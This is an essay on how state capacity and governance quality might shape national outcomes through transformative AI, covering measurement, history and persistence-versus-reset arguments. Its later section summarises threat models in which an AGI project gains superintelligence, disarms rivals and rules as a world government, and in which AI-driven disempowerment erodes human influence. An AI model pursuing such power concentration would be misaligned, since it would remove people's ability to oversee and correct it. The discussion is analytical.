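# State capacity, governance quality and how societies fare through transformative AI

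## What state capacity and governance quality are, and what faring well would mean

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, which includes taxing, administering, enforcing the law and gathering information. Governance quality is broader. It is how well and how fairly people in office use public power, including their competence, control of corruption, the rule of law and accountability. Researchers have linked both to growth, health and peace. It is unclear whether those links will hold through transformative AI, meaning AI that affects society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Countries with competent bureaucracies, working courts and trusted institutions may absorb the technology, regulate it and share its gains better than other countries, or their present advantages may not matter much. The answer also affects whether it is worth building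 capacity now, when nobody knows how much of the present order will survive.

Two countries can have the same income per head but be governed very differently. In one, the tax office knows what most firms earn, courts settle contract disputes within months and officials get their jobs by examination. In the other, the state gets most of its revenue from customs duties, judges take bribes and the last census is twenty years old. If both gained access to the same AI systems on the same day, at the same price, the well-governed country might pull ahead because its hospitals, firms and regulators could put the systems to use. Or the badly governed country might catch up by using them to run the kind of tax office it never had.

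Countries with similar incomes sometimes fare very differently. The Economics Observatory, a British outlet in which economists explain research, compares Mongolia and Peru, which both have a GDP per head of roughly $15,000 to $16,000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Peru had 45% more deaths than expected from earlier trends, and Mongolia had 1.4% more. Kuwait, at $46,000, had 32% more, while New Zealand, at $49,000, had slightly fewer than expected. Income alone does not explain these differences, but the pairs prove little about government by themselves, because pandemic deaths also depend on geography, crowding and luck.

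### The parts of state capacity

Adam Smith thought a country needed little more to grow rich than "peace, easy taxes, and a tolerable administration of justice". Besley, Persson and Dann (2021), in *Pillars of Prosperity*, base their account of the state on that remark. They take "easy taxes" to mean fiscal capacity, the ability to raise broad-based taxes through a competent bureaucracy, whatever the rate. They interpret the administration of justice as legal capacity, the ability to protect property, enforce contracts and regulate markets. To these they add collective capacity, the ability to turn resources into public goods and services. Others call much of this administrative capacity, which Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, link to skilled officials, record keeping, monitoring and reach across the territory. Hanson and Sigman also treat coercive capacity,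 the power to keep order and defend borders, as a separate category.

These abilities take years to build. *The origins of state capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009) models how past investments in legal and fiscal capacity limit the policies a government can choose today. A finance minister can tax the profits of AI companies only if earlier ministers built an agency able to find and assess those profits. Besley and Persson also conclude that legal and fiscal capacity are typically complements, so more of one raises the return on the other.

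That fits what Hanson and Sigman found when they tried to separate the parts statistically. They tested models with one, two and three dimensions, and only the one-dimensional model gave consistent results. The Economics Observatory takes nearly the opposite view, that there is no single capacity, because the same state can do one job well and another badly. These views can both be right. Countries that tax well tend to administer well, so one number ranks them reasonably well, but it doesn't reliably predict how a particular ministry will handle a particular task. For AI, the particular task may matter a great deal, since a country with a good customs service won't necessarily have a good software regulator.

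Observers can also easily mistake a state's choice not to do something for an inability to do it. A state that provides little public housing may lack the means, or its voters may not want any. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, whom Hanson and Sigman cite, separates a state's scope from its strength for this reason. The United States government, for example, takes on relatively little but enforces its laws strongly within those limits.

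### Accountability, the rule of law and trust

A government can carry out bad decisions very effectively. Accountability means that courts, legislatures, voters and the press can check and replace those who hold state power. The rule of law requires officials to obey the law themselves, which is different from being able to enforce it on others. Institutional trust is people's belief that public bodies and fellow citizens will act competently and fairly.

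A state can have high capacity without being highly democratic. Singapore has one of the 25 highest scores in Hanson and Sigman's capacity estimates for 2015, which they cite as a sign that they measured capacity and not democratic governance. Imam and Jalles (2025), in *Forging Strength*, call institutions the "rules of the game" and state capacity the ability to play it, and warn that high capacity can also help despotic regimes entrench elites and repress opposition. Using data on 108 developing countries, Imam and Temple (2025), in *State Capacity and Growth Regimes*, found that high capacity helped sustain growth and keep slumps from deepening, but that democracy may protect better against the worst slumps. They suggest that the ability to remove failing leaders could be the reason, but they did not test this.

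Trust in government can be low even where the state is capable. Only about four in ten people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, trust their national government, according to a survey that the Economics Observatory cites. A study of 3.3 million survey respondents in 166 countries, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth Experiences and Trust in Government* (2026), found that people who had lived through faster growth trusted their governments more, with larger effects in democracies. The study found no similar effect on trust in other people. Some trust in government therefore results from prosperity, and may not have helped to produce it.

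### How researchers measure them

The simplest measure of capacity is tax revenue as a share of GDP. To tax people, a state has to find them, keep records on them and make them pay, so revenue reflects several abilities. But among capable states the level of tax is mostly a political choice, and a low-tax country may be able to collect far more than it does. The mix of taxes is often more informative than the total. Officials can collect a tariff by watching a port, whereas an income tax needs records on millions of people. By this measure, poorer states have made progress. Besley and colleagues count almost twenty countries that drew over 40% of their tax revenue from trade in 2000, and only seven in 2010.

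Expert ratings cover things that revenue figures cannot, such as whether officials treat like cases alike. The *International Country Risk Guide*, a commercial service, rates the quality of bureaucracies, and the V-Dem project asks country specialists how impartial public administration is. But an analyst who sees a thriving economy may assume that the bureaucracy behind it is good.

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) pool many such judgements. They cover over 200 economies from 1996 to 2024 and give each one six separate scores: for government effectiveness, the quality of regulation, the rule of law, how well the state controls corruption, political stability, and the say that citizens have in choosing their government and holding it to account. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, describe how the Bank's staff build them from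 35 sources, which are surveys of households and firms and assessments by experts. Staff first put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 becomes 0.33, and average the answers from each source. They then fit the model

y = α + β(g + ε)

where y is one source's rating of a country, g is the country's true level of governance, which nobody observes, and ε is the error in that rating. The terms α and β correct for raters who mark generously or bunch their marks together. The estimate of g is a weighted average of the corrected ratings, in which a source with error variance σ² gets a weight proportional to 1/σ², so noisier sources count for less.

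The method also produces wide margins of error. In 2024 a little over 60% of country pairs differed by more than the uncertainty, so more than a third could not be ranked with confidence. Averaging removes errors that differ from source to source, but not those that all the raters share. Changes over time also need careful interpretation. The Economics Observatory notes that the United Kingdom's score for government effectiveness has fallen by 0.65 since 2005, on a scale of about −2.5 to 2.5, against a fall of 0.54 in Afghanistan. This probably doesn't mean that Britain lost more working government than Afghanistan did, because the two countries started from very different levels and the scores measure raters' perceptions.

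Hanson and Sigman's measure combines 21 indicators, including tax data, census frequency, military spending and expert ratings, into one yearly estimate per country from 1960 to 2015. The indicators most correlated with it are a state's statistical capacity (0.83, where 1 is a perfect match) and the quality of its bureaucracy (0.81). The number of police officers per head is almost uncorrelated with it (0.03), perhaps because weak states hire more of them. Hanson and Sigman checked the estimate against an experiment in which other researchers posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and waited for the postal service to return them. At a given income, a country one point higher on the capacity scale returned about 21 percentage points more of the letters, and returned them about 69 days sooner. One point is a large difference, roughly the standard deviation across all countries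 and years. The estimate doesn't cover the years after 2015, and it has some of the same biases as the ratings that go into it.

These measures agree fairly well on average. For example, the Hanson and Sigman estimate correlates at 0.91 with the WGI score for government effectiveness. But *Measures of state capacity*, a comparison of seven common measures, found that even closely correlated ones can lead to completely different statistical conclusions, because they disagree sharply about certain countries. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of a result that holds on only one measure.

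### Why governance is hard to separate from income

Rich countries are usually well governed. Hanson and Sigman's estimate of state capacity correlates at 0.79 with the logarithm of GDP per head. Rich countries also tend to have healthier, better-educated populations and fewer civil wars. Besley and colleagues call these groupings development clusters. They don't try to isolate causes in their data, because in their theory capacity and prosperity reinforce each other. So if well-governed countries use more AI, the reason could be their governance, their wealth, their schools or an older cause of all three.

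Researchers have long disputed whether better governance causes growth or growth improves governance. Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued in the 2000s that there was far more reason to believe the second. They also suspected a halo effect, in which recent growth makes raters think better of a government. In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions* they conceded that the WGI were arguably the best possible case for measuring governance by perceptions, but they still had doubts about them.

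Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, who created the WGI, reran the halo test across all six indicators and several years in *Growth and Governance* (2006). In the test's original form, higher growth over the previous two years went with better ratings in 32 of 42 regressions. When they used the logarithm of income and a schooling measure available for about 150 countries instead of about 100, that fell to 6 of 42, and in 7 the relation was negative. Even on the critics' terms, the halo explained at most 5.6% of the variation in government effectiveness. These results answer the charge of biased ratings well, but they answer the question of cause less well, because Kaufmann and colleagues also found that long-run growth goes with a more professional civil service, which growth may help fund.

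Economists try to get around the problem by looking for events that change governance without affecting growth in any other way. Imam and Jalles use deadly natural disasters as triggers for state-building, and waves of democratisation among countries with similar incomes as triggers for institutional reform. They find that better institutions raise growth, and that state capacity raises it most when institutions also improve. Disasters are a doubtful choice because an earthquake also damages the economy directly.

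Comparing countries at equal income, as with the two imagined ones, is an easier remedy, but it can understate the effect of governance. If good government is part of why a country became rich, holding income fixed removes part of that effect. Comparisons that ignore income usually overstate the effect.

### What it would mean to fare well

A country could fare well in at least three ways during the transition, the period in which transformative AI arrives and the economy and politics reorganise around it. Absorption means putting the technology to productive use across the economy, which takes more than inventing it or having access to it. Regulating harms means preventing or containing damage such as fraud, accidents and the state's own misuse of AI. Sharing gains means that most people benefit, through wages, public services, taxes and transfers, or wider ownership.

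Success in one of these does not guarantee success in another. A country might use AI throughout its offices and factories while a few owners keep nearly all the profit, or protect its citizens so cautiously that its hospitals get AI tools ten years late. Averages can also hide wide gaps within a country, as school results show. The Netherlands has a GDP per head about 60% above Estonia's, yet its pupils score lower in mathematics on average, and the Economics Observatory finds the widest gap between strong and weak pupils there. Summary governance scores can hide differences too. *Institutional architecture and prosperity* (Campomanes, Dannaoui-Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that countries with similar overall freedom scores can have fundamentally different institutions, and that lopsided systems tend to have wider inequality. AI preparedness indices may hide similar differences because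 they combine infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation into one number.

### Persistence and reset

The definition of transformative AI turns on effects, so a system could surpass every expert and still not qualify if it changed little about how people live and work. It also leaves open what happens to existing differences between countries. Suppose G is a country's governance before the transition, relative to other countries, and Y is how well it fares afterwards, both on a common scale. Then

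Y = ρG + u

where u stands for everything else, including luck, and ρ (rho) says how much of the earlier difference carries through.

The persistence model puts ρ close to 1, so differences between societies before the transition still shape outcomes afterwards. The recent past supports this as a starting point. Most countries with high scores in Hanson and Sigman's data for 1975 still had high scores in 2015. Imam and Temple found that developing countries moved fairly often between growth, stagnation and collapse but seldom between levels of state capacity. According to Jiang and colleagues, only about 7% of economies made a statistically clear improvement on a typical WGI dimension between 2004 and 2024, and about 6% clearly declined. Wide margins of error hide some real movement, but overall the evidence points to slow change.

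The reset model puts ρ close to 0, meaning that the transition overrides earlier differences and later outcomes depend little on them. This could happen if AI did the work of a bureaucracy for any government that can run it, or if it shifted power so far towards whoever controls the most advanced systems that the quality of a country's courts hardly mattered. A reset could leave countries further apart than before, along new lines. Individual countries have gone through something similar. Somalia, Libya, Venezuela and Syria were among the biggest losers of capacity between 1975 and 2015, while Uganda, Bolivia and Rwanda were among the biggest gainers. But these changes happened separately, while most other states kept their relative positions. The reset model requires such upheaval nearly everywhere at once.

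Most plausible futures lie between the two, and ρ could differ by outcome. For example, old differences in tax administration might still determine who shares the gains long after they stop affecting who can use the technology. The value of ρ could also be negative if capable governments turn AI against their own citizens.

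## The view that present institutions will decide who gains

The main argument for the persistence model, made by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), is that a large enough shock widens the differences between countries. They call such a shock a critical juncture, a major event or combination of events that upsets the economic or political balance in a society. Two countries that were much alike beforehand respond to it differently because power is spread slightly differently in each, and their responses set them on separate paths. In the equation Y = ρG + u, this would make ρ greater than 1.

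### Wages and serfdom after the Black Death

According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the plague that reached Europe in the 1340s killed about half the people wherever it struck. Many peasants were then serfs, who owed their lord unpaid labour and could not leave without permission. The deaths made labour scarce everywhere, so surviving peasants could demand better terms, but lords also had more reason to keep them by force.

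In 1351, England's rulers introduced the Statute of Laborers, which fixed wages at their level before the plague and made prison the penalty for leaving an employer without permission. Workers moved anyway, and the government stopped trying to enforce the law after the Peasants' Revolt of 1381. In *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, a survey of the research, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) put the number of English serfs in 1300 at 2 million, or half the population. By 1500 there were only a few thousand.

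Landlords in eastern Europe got their way because they were slightly better organised than western lords and had larger estates, and because the towns a serf might escape to were smaller and weaker. When western cities began to buy eastern grain in bulk after 1500, these landlords demanded more work. In Mecklenburg, in eastern Germany, workers owed a few days of unpaid labour a year in 1500, one day a week in 1550 and three days a week by 1600.

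Historians still disagree about why the two regions diverged. According to Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, some stress the grain trade. Others stress that landlords struggled to stick together, since each gained by hiring at the market wage while the rest held out. Another explanation is that Western rulers increasingly paid for armies out of taxes and so could disappoint their nobles, whereas weaker rulers needed the nobles' soldiers and let them hold peasants as serfs.

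There is good evidence for one part of this explanation, that a shortage of workers leads to more coercion when the workers have nowhere else to go. In *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) collected thousands of serf labour contracts from Estonian manors and compared places that lost many people in three plagues between 1605 and 1712 with places that lost few. The deaths were unrelated to a range of local conditions before each plague, so the comparison is fairly close to an experiment. Where more people died, lords demanded more labour, and the increase was larger where serfs had fewer alternatives. But Estonia's manors all had the same institutions, so the study can't show that institutions caused the split between east and west.

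The English case also fits poorly with the view that capable states do best. English peasants gained partly because their government could not enforce its decisions. A more capable state might have kept wages down for decades. The example supports the claim that the balance of power matters in a shock, and that balance is closer to accountability than to state capacity.

Acemoglu and Robinson also give chance a large role. They think England's path to parliamentary government depended on its unlikely defeat of the Spanish Armada in 1588, which owed something to bad weather. They describe the differences that mattered as small and partly random in origin. This makes the theory much easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Nobody in 1346 could have known that the size of eastern estates would matter, and today's governance scores may not measure whatever turns out to matter for AI. However,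 Acemoglu and Robinson add that larger initial differences lead to wider divergence, and the present differences between countries are large.

### Applying the argument to AI

In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (2026), Sarosh Nagar and David Eaves of University College London argue that AI will be another critical juncture. The Great Divergence was the period in which industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest. Nagar and Eaves give four reasons to expect institutions to diverge again.

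AI affects many sectors in different ways, so countries will face many separate choices and make them differently. It also advances faster than lawmakers can respond. Nagar and Eaves cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. When lawmakers fall behind, old laws still determine what happens. For example, a 2024 study found that American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because specific laws covered only the first kind of complaint. China had passed rules on deepfakes in 2022, though officials often applied them poorly.

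Access is also very unequal. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, and most of the computing power for AI is in two countries. Finally, governments disagree about what AI is. Nagar and Eaves contrast AI with Covid-19, which nearly all governments in 2020 would have agreed was an infectious disease. The United Arab Emirates saw AI as a way to industrialise and appointed the world's first AI minister. Britain worried more about large-scale harm and set up an institute to test AI models. Other governments expect little beyond disruption to jobs and have organised themselves accordingly.

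They conclude from this that the faster AI capabilities develop and the more concentrated those capabilities become, the more institutions around the world will diverge. If progress is slow and the technology spreads widely, governments have time to copy what works elsewhere.

The rule seems plausible, but it is about how far institutions will diverge, and countries with very different institutions can do equally well. Only the argument about slow-moving law depends much on the quality of existing government. A country can lack chips or internet access because it is poor, and the United Arab Emirates acted early without the accountability that Acemoglu and Robinson consider essential to lasting growth.

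### How institutions would affect each outcome

The persistence view needs a mechanism for each of the three outcomes to explain why better-governed countries would fare better. For absorption, the mechanism is mostly investment and complements. A hospital that wants to use AI to read scans needs steady electricity, digital records, trained staff and a rule about who pays when the system misses a tumour. Private firms can supply some of this, but much of it depends on public bodies. Nagar and Eaves cite a European Commission survey in which firms named legal barriers, such as uncertainty over liability, among the top obstacles to using AI. *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article from the United Nations Development Programme, describes how the One Laptop per Child scheme delivered computers to schools without trained teachers, local content or reliable connections, and many of the laptops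 went unused.

Capable institutions can regulate harms better because they have better information. A regulator with its own engineers can test a system and may find a fault before the public does, while a ministry that cannot inspect the system it buys may not learn of the fault until it has hurt people. Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, warns in the slide deck *The Next Great Divergence* that weak regulators will come to depend on opaque foreign systems they cannot audit. Nagar and Eaves's first recommendation to governments is to learn the current state of the technology, since the technical advice many of them get is months or years old.

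A government needs taxes and records to share the gains from AI. Suppose an insurer replaces half its claims staff with AI and its profits double. The government needs a tax office that can trace those profits and a welfare agency that knows who has lost work. Schellekens points out that many poorer countries lack the registries to do this, and that Viet Nam and the Philippines could lose jobs without the budget to cushion the loss. Even a capable state could choose to let the insurer's owners keep all the gains.

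Schellekens mostly compares rich countries with poor ones, so the slides do not show how much of the gap is due to governance and how much to money. UNDP itself thinks that AI could also help poorer countries catch up, and that the gap will widen only if governments fail to act.

### Spreading AI and inventing it

The countries that build the most advanced AI may not gain the most from it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that economic power shifts towards the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy fastest. Such a technology has uses in nearly every industry, as electricity does. Ding argues that it spreads with the help of "skill infrastructure", the schools, training and professional standards that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. He thinks scholars have paid too much attention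 to which country invents things in the leading industries of the day, such as textiles and steam, or later electricity and chemicals.

If Ding is right, a country without a leading AI company could still do very well, and institutions would matter more than laboratories. However, the institutions Ding emphasises are mainly for education and training. A country could be good at these and still have weak courts, so evidence for Ding's theory only partly supports the broader claim about governance. Ding's theory is also about national power, and a country can become more powerful without most of its people becoming better off.

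In *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (2025), Keegan McBride, an adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, argues that competent civil services will help decide which states lead in AI. Someone has to plan projects as large as doubling a country's electricity supply and manage an economy that AI has disrupted. States that rebuild their administration around AI could then export their systems and standards. India has already exported the India Stack, a set of digital identity and payment tools, to other developing countries.

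McBride's examples support Ding's argument better than they support a claim about which countries lead in building AI. Estonia and Denmark have some of the best digital governments in the world, yet the European Union depends on American companies for most of its technology. The United States leads in building AI but, in McBride's view, has no clear idea of what an AI-enabled bureaucracy should look like. Good administration may therefore help a country use AI, but it has not been enough to make one a leader in building it. McBride also thinks that if America and Europe fail to invest, China could build the digital systems of most of the world's governments, and that these systems would probably be efficient and would favour authoritarian values.

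### Capacity and institutions in growth data

If governance will determine who gains from AI, it should already affect growth. In an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Imam and Jalles tried to separate the effect of state capacity from that of institutional quality in up to 130 countries between 1970 and 2022. They measured capacity with Hanson and Sigman's estimate, which ends in 2015, and institutional quality with the World Bank's government effectiveness score and V-Dem's index of political civil liberties.

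Governance changes slowly and partly follows income, so they looked for surprises. They predicted each country's score from its score a year earlier, its GDP per head and its population:

log(GOVₜ) = α + β₁ log(GOVₜ₋₁) + β₂ log(GDPₜ) + β₃ log(POPₜ) + eₜ

The term e is the part of the score that the prediction misses. They counted a year as a shock if e was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. They then ran a separate regression for each of the next eight years to see how far GDP per head had moved since the shock, a method called local projections. The regressions controlled for investment, inflation, trade, population growth and policy uncertainty.

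| Surprise improvement in | Effect on GDP per head after eight years |
|---|---|
| State capacity | No statistically significant effect |
| Government effectiveness | About 2% higher |
| Political civil liberties | About 4% higher |

Imam and Jalles found that in advanced economies, a jump in state capacity raised GDP where government effectiveness was already high and lowered it where effectiveness was low. In developing economies, it made no clear difference in either case. In both groups, improvements in government effectiveness helped only where state capacity was high. They conclude that governments should build the two together.

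This gives the persistence view some support, though less than the paper's conclusion suggests. The World Bank's effectiveness score covers the quality of public services and the competence of civil servants, which many researchers would call state capacity, and it closely tracks Hanson and Sigman's estimate of capacity. The finding that institutions matter and capacity alone does not may therefore depend partly on how the measures were labelled. The effectiveness results also come from only 55 countries. In one of the paper's checks, past growth helped predict the capacity shocks, so in that case growth could be affecting capacity rather than the reverse.

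The effects are also modest, since two per cent over eight years is about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Schellekens suggests that AI could add two percentage points or more to annual growth, which over eight years would make an economy about 17% larger. If governance decided which countries got that extra growth, it would matter far more than it did in the IMF data. But those data don't show that it would, because they cover a period with no technology shock of that size.

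### What would have to be true

The persistence view makes several claims that evidence could contradict:

- Among countries with similar incomes, the better-governed ones put earlier general-purpose technologies to use sooner. If income and schooling explain the whole difference, the case for absorption is weak.
- The same pattern already appears in the use of AI, beyond what income and internet access would predict.
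- Capable and trusted governments act on a new danger earlier than others facing the same danger, and their people suffer less from it.
- When a country receives a sudden windfall, such as oil revenue, more of it reaches ordinary people if the state is capable. If the benefit appears only where rulers are also accountable, capacity alone is not enough.
- Weak states can't catch up within a few years, either through reform or by using AI to do the work of the officials they lack.
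- National governments can still tax and regulate the owners of the most advanced AI. A good tax office is of limited use if the profits and the systems are both out of its reach.

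## The view that transformative AI will override present differences in governance

Some people expect transformative AI to override present differences in governance because they doubt that national governments will keep control over whoever owns the most advanced AI. Others think AI will make good administration cheap for everyone, or will remove the reasons governments have for serving their citizens. These arguments come from separate debates about superintelligence, automation and economic growth. Some imply that badly governed countries will catch up, while others imply that well-governed countries will lose their good governance.

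### Control of the most advanced systems

One reason to expect transformative AI to override present differences in governance is that a single AI project could end up ruling the world. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought that its author calls work in progress, makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match people at most cognitive work.

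Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it will follow. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would then control that system and its successors. If AGI speeds up AI research enough, the project will soon have superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, while its rivals do not. Forethought considers such an "intelligence explosion" fairly likely. With that lead, the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army quickly, disarm other powers and stop them from developing superintelligence themselves. It would then in effect be a world government. It could give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

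Few countries have the computing power for such a project. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, an ongoing data collection by the research organisation Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. China is a distant second, and one of its large AI data centres, Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

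Most other countries are much further behind. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud data centres offering the chips that AI needs. Almost none of them can spend on the scale of the leaders. American technology companies will spend around $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

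Good governance has not been enough to make countries leaders in AI. Europe has many of the world's best-governed countries, but *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) found that it hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Germany, France and Japan used to be leaders in high-performance computing, but Epoch AI describes their role in AI clusters as marginal, mainly because large technology companies, most of them American, now dominate the field.

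The world-government argument requires progress to be very fast, continue for a long time and depend little on anyone outside the project. Forethought accepts that bottlenecks might slow everything down, or that competitors might soon catch up. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its own government could notice and take it over. Other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, unless the leader shared its models. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and political power, expect several powers to share the lead. They think that robotics will hold back explosive growth, and that some research can't be done quickly on computers alone.

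If this view is right, a small, well-run state such as Estonia could still be good at using AI, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes as "relevance in deployment rather than parity at the frontier". It could also attract data centres. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that how soon a data centre gets power affects its returns more than energy prices or tax breaks do, so a country that issues permits and connects sites to the grid quickly has an advantage. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, suggests that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a region that owned a meaningful share of the world's computing power.

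But none of this would allow Estonia to insist on access. That kind of bargaining power comes from controlling something the leader needs. The Netherlands has some because the Dutch company ASML makes machines essential to producing advanced chips, and it would have much less without ASML, however good its courts were. Negele and colleagues think that even Europe as a whole has limited influence, and might have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and falling behind. Competent administration would still help a small state use the access it was given well, so control by a few powers would reduce but not eliminate the value of good government there.

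### Buying administrative skill

Another argument is that AI could give badly governed countries the skills they lack. Drago and Laine point out that talent is surprisingly hard to buy, because talented people are rare, it often takes talent to recognise them, and many of the best care about things other than pay. AI that can replace workers would remove these obstacles, because anyone who could afford the computing power could run a copy of the best system.

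The same would apply to governments. A finance ministry that has never managed to hire enough auditors could rent AI systems to do the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI systems to analyse data around the clock, apply policies more consistently than officials do and perhaps cost less in the long run. If somebody keeps them under control, they also won't take bribes or build power bases of their own. If a country had spent a century building an honest tax office, its neighbours could then get most of the same benefits within a few years. This is the hopeful version of the reset, in which ρ falls because weak states improve.

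The reply is that weak states lack more than skill. An automated auditor needs records to audit and a court that will enforce its findings. A minister who profits from corrupt customs officers has little reason to replace them with software that follows the rules. Schellekens's warning about regulators who depend on foreign systems they can't audit applies here too, since a ministry might use such systems to do work it couldn't do before, but lose the ability to check that work.

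### Governments that no longer need their people

Good government could also decay where it now exists. In Drago and Laine's version of this argument, the process begins in the labour market. Companies stop hiring junior staff once AI does the same work for less, then cut progressively more senior staff as the systems improve. Firms that hold out lose business to competitors that automate. Robots later replace manual workers too. As capital (data centres, software and machines) increasingly replaces labour, most people lose their wages and their bargaining power.

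Drago and Laine argue that powerful institutions look after ordinary people because people produce income and can threaten their rulers' hold on power, by voting or by revolt. States therefore have reason to build schools, protect property and allow free speech. If most revenue came from AI companies, educating an engineer would bring the treasury little, and the government would be in much the same position as one funded by oil. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to staff their ministries and armies. They call the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse".

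Drago and Laine also suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies and the firms around them. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the AI share reached levels like these, they would take it as a sign that the curse had set in.

A government might keep serving its people out of principle, but competition could put it at a disadvantage. Drago and Laine borrow an example from research on how technology shapes states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small chariot-riding elite had bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron could arm whole infantries, and inequality fell. They think AI could reverse that change. A country that taxed AI heavily to give everyone an income might fall behind countries that did not.

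*Gradual Disempowerment* is about a wider loss of human influence, in which nobody needs to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues argue in six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems depend on human work and thought.
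3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Problems spread between systems, as when companies use their wealth to change laws and public opinion.
6. If enough systems drift in this way, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may even struggle to stay alive.

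Kulveit and colleagues' discussion of states covers taxes, security forces and law. Their tax argument is close to Drago and Laine's. On security, they note that soldiers and police can refuse orders, so a government takes a risk if it mistreats the population they come from. Automated forces would remove that check, and better surveillance could stop protests before they had any effect. The law might become so complex that nobody could follow it without AI.

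In this account, the redistribution that a capable welfare state might see as the solution would give the government leverage over people, because those who once paid for the state would depend on it for their income. Such a state might also look very well governed, and its score for government effectiveness could rise even as its accountability disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues describe one with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, in which elections still take place but decide little.

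Norway is the obvious counterexample, which Drago and Laine discuss. It had a stable democracy and an honest, effective bureaucracy before it found oil, and its people have shared in the wealth. Drago and Laine reply that few states are as well governed, and that becoming so takes a long time. They also think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. But here they concede a lot to the persistence view, because if only countries with strong institutions escape, governance before the transition determines which countries do. Their argument leads to a reset only if the new incentives eventually wear down even the best institutions.

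People might keep their political power even if AI made their work unnecessary. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. This is some evidence that political power can outlast economic usefulness, although pensioners have working relatives and once paid taxes themselves. People might find it much harder to keep that power in a society where hardly anyone worked.

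*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different step, arguing that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while society is disrupted. The objection has some force, since AI companies need electricity, chips and enforceable contracts, and a serious breakdown could slow them too. Losing their customers might matter less. Drago and Laine think much of the economy could eventually run without ordinary consumers, with companies and governments trading land, energy and computing power among themselves.

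### Growth that dwarfs earlier gaps

If growth became many times faster, today's differences might look small. A country twice as rich as its neighbour is about 35 years ahead when both grow at 2% a year, but would be less than three years ahead if both grew at 30%. Imam and Jalles linked a surprise improvement in government effectiveness to a gain of about 2% of GDP after eight years, which would equal roughly four weeks of growth at that rate. A country's starting point would then matter less than how soon it got access to AI and put it to use.

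However, this assumes that every country grows at the same rate once it starts. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores what might happen otherwise. After AGI, a country could turn its output into more machine labour, which would produce more output, and so on. A simple equation for this is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. It implies a growth rate of kY, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose one economy starts out twice as large as another. The equation gives the larger one infinite output at some date, so it can't hold for ever, but halfway to that date the ratio between them has gone from 2:1 to 3:1. Nine-tenths of the way there, it is 11:1.

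One obstacle to this, according to Forethought, is that smaller economies can trade with one another and grow as a bloc, so a single country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter, but Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable shift would raise the American share to about 70%. Copying is a bigger obstacle, because countries behind the frontier can adopt technology without inventing it, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would have good reason to sell their services abroad, for example to German manufacturers.

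Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. It also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models when a leader in AI keeps its lead over a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology, adoption and hardware. In thousands of simulations, either the follower caught up or a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. Dominance did not require an intelligence explosion, because wide use of AI could generate data that improved the technology, and profits could pay for more hardware. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and works reliably, so it can't be used to estimate how likely either result is.

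The follower's best chance was to act while the gap was still small. Sytsma therefore recommends preparing options in advance and building the ability to analyse events and decide quickly, because there may be too little time for normal policymaking. Both are forms of state capacity. Fast growth could make inherited wealth matter less and still increase the value of a government that responds in time.

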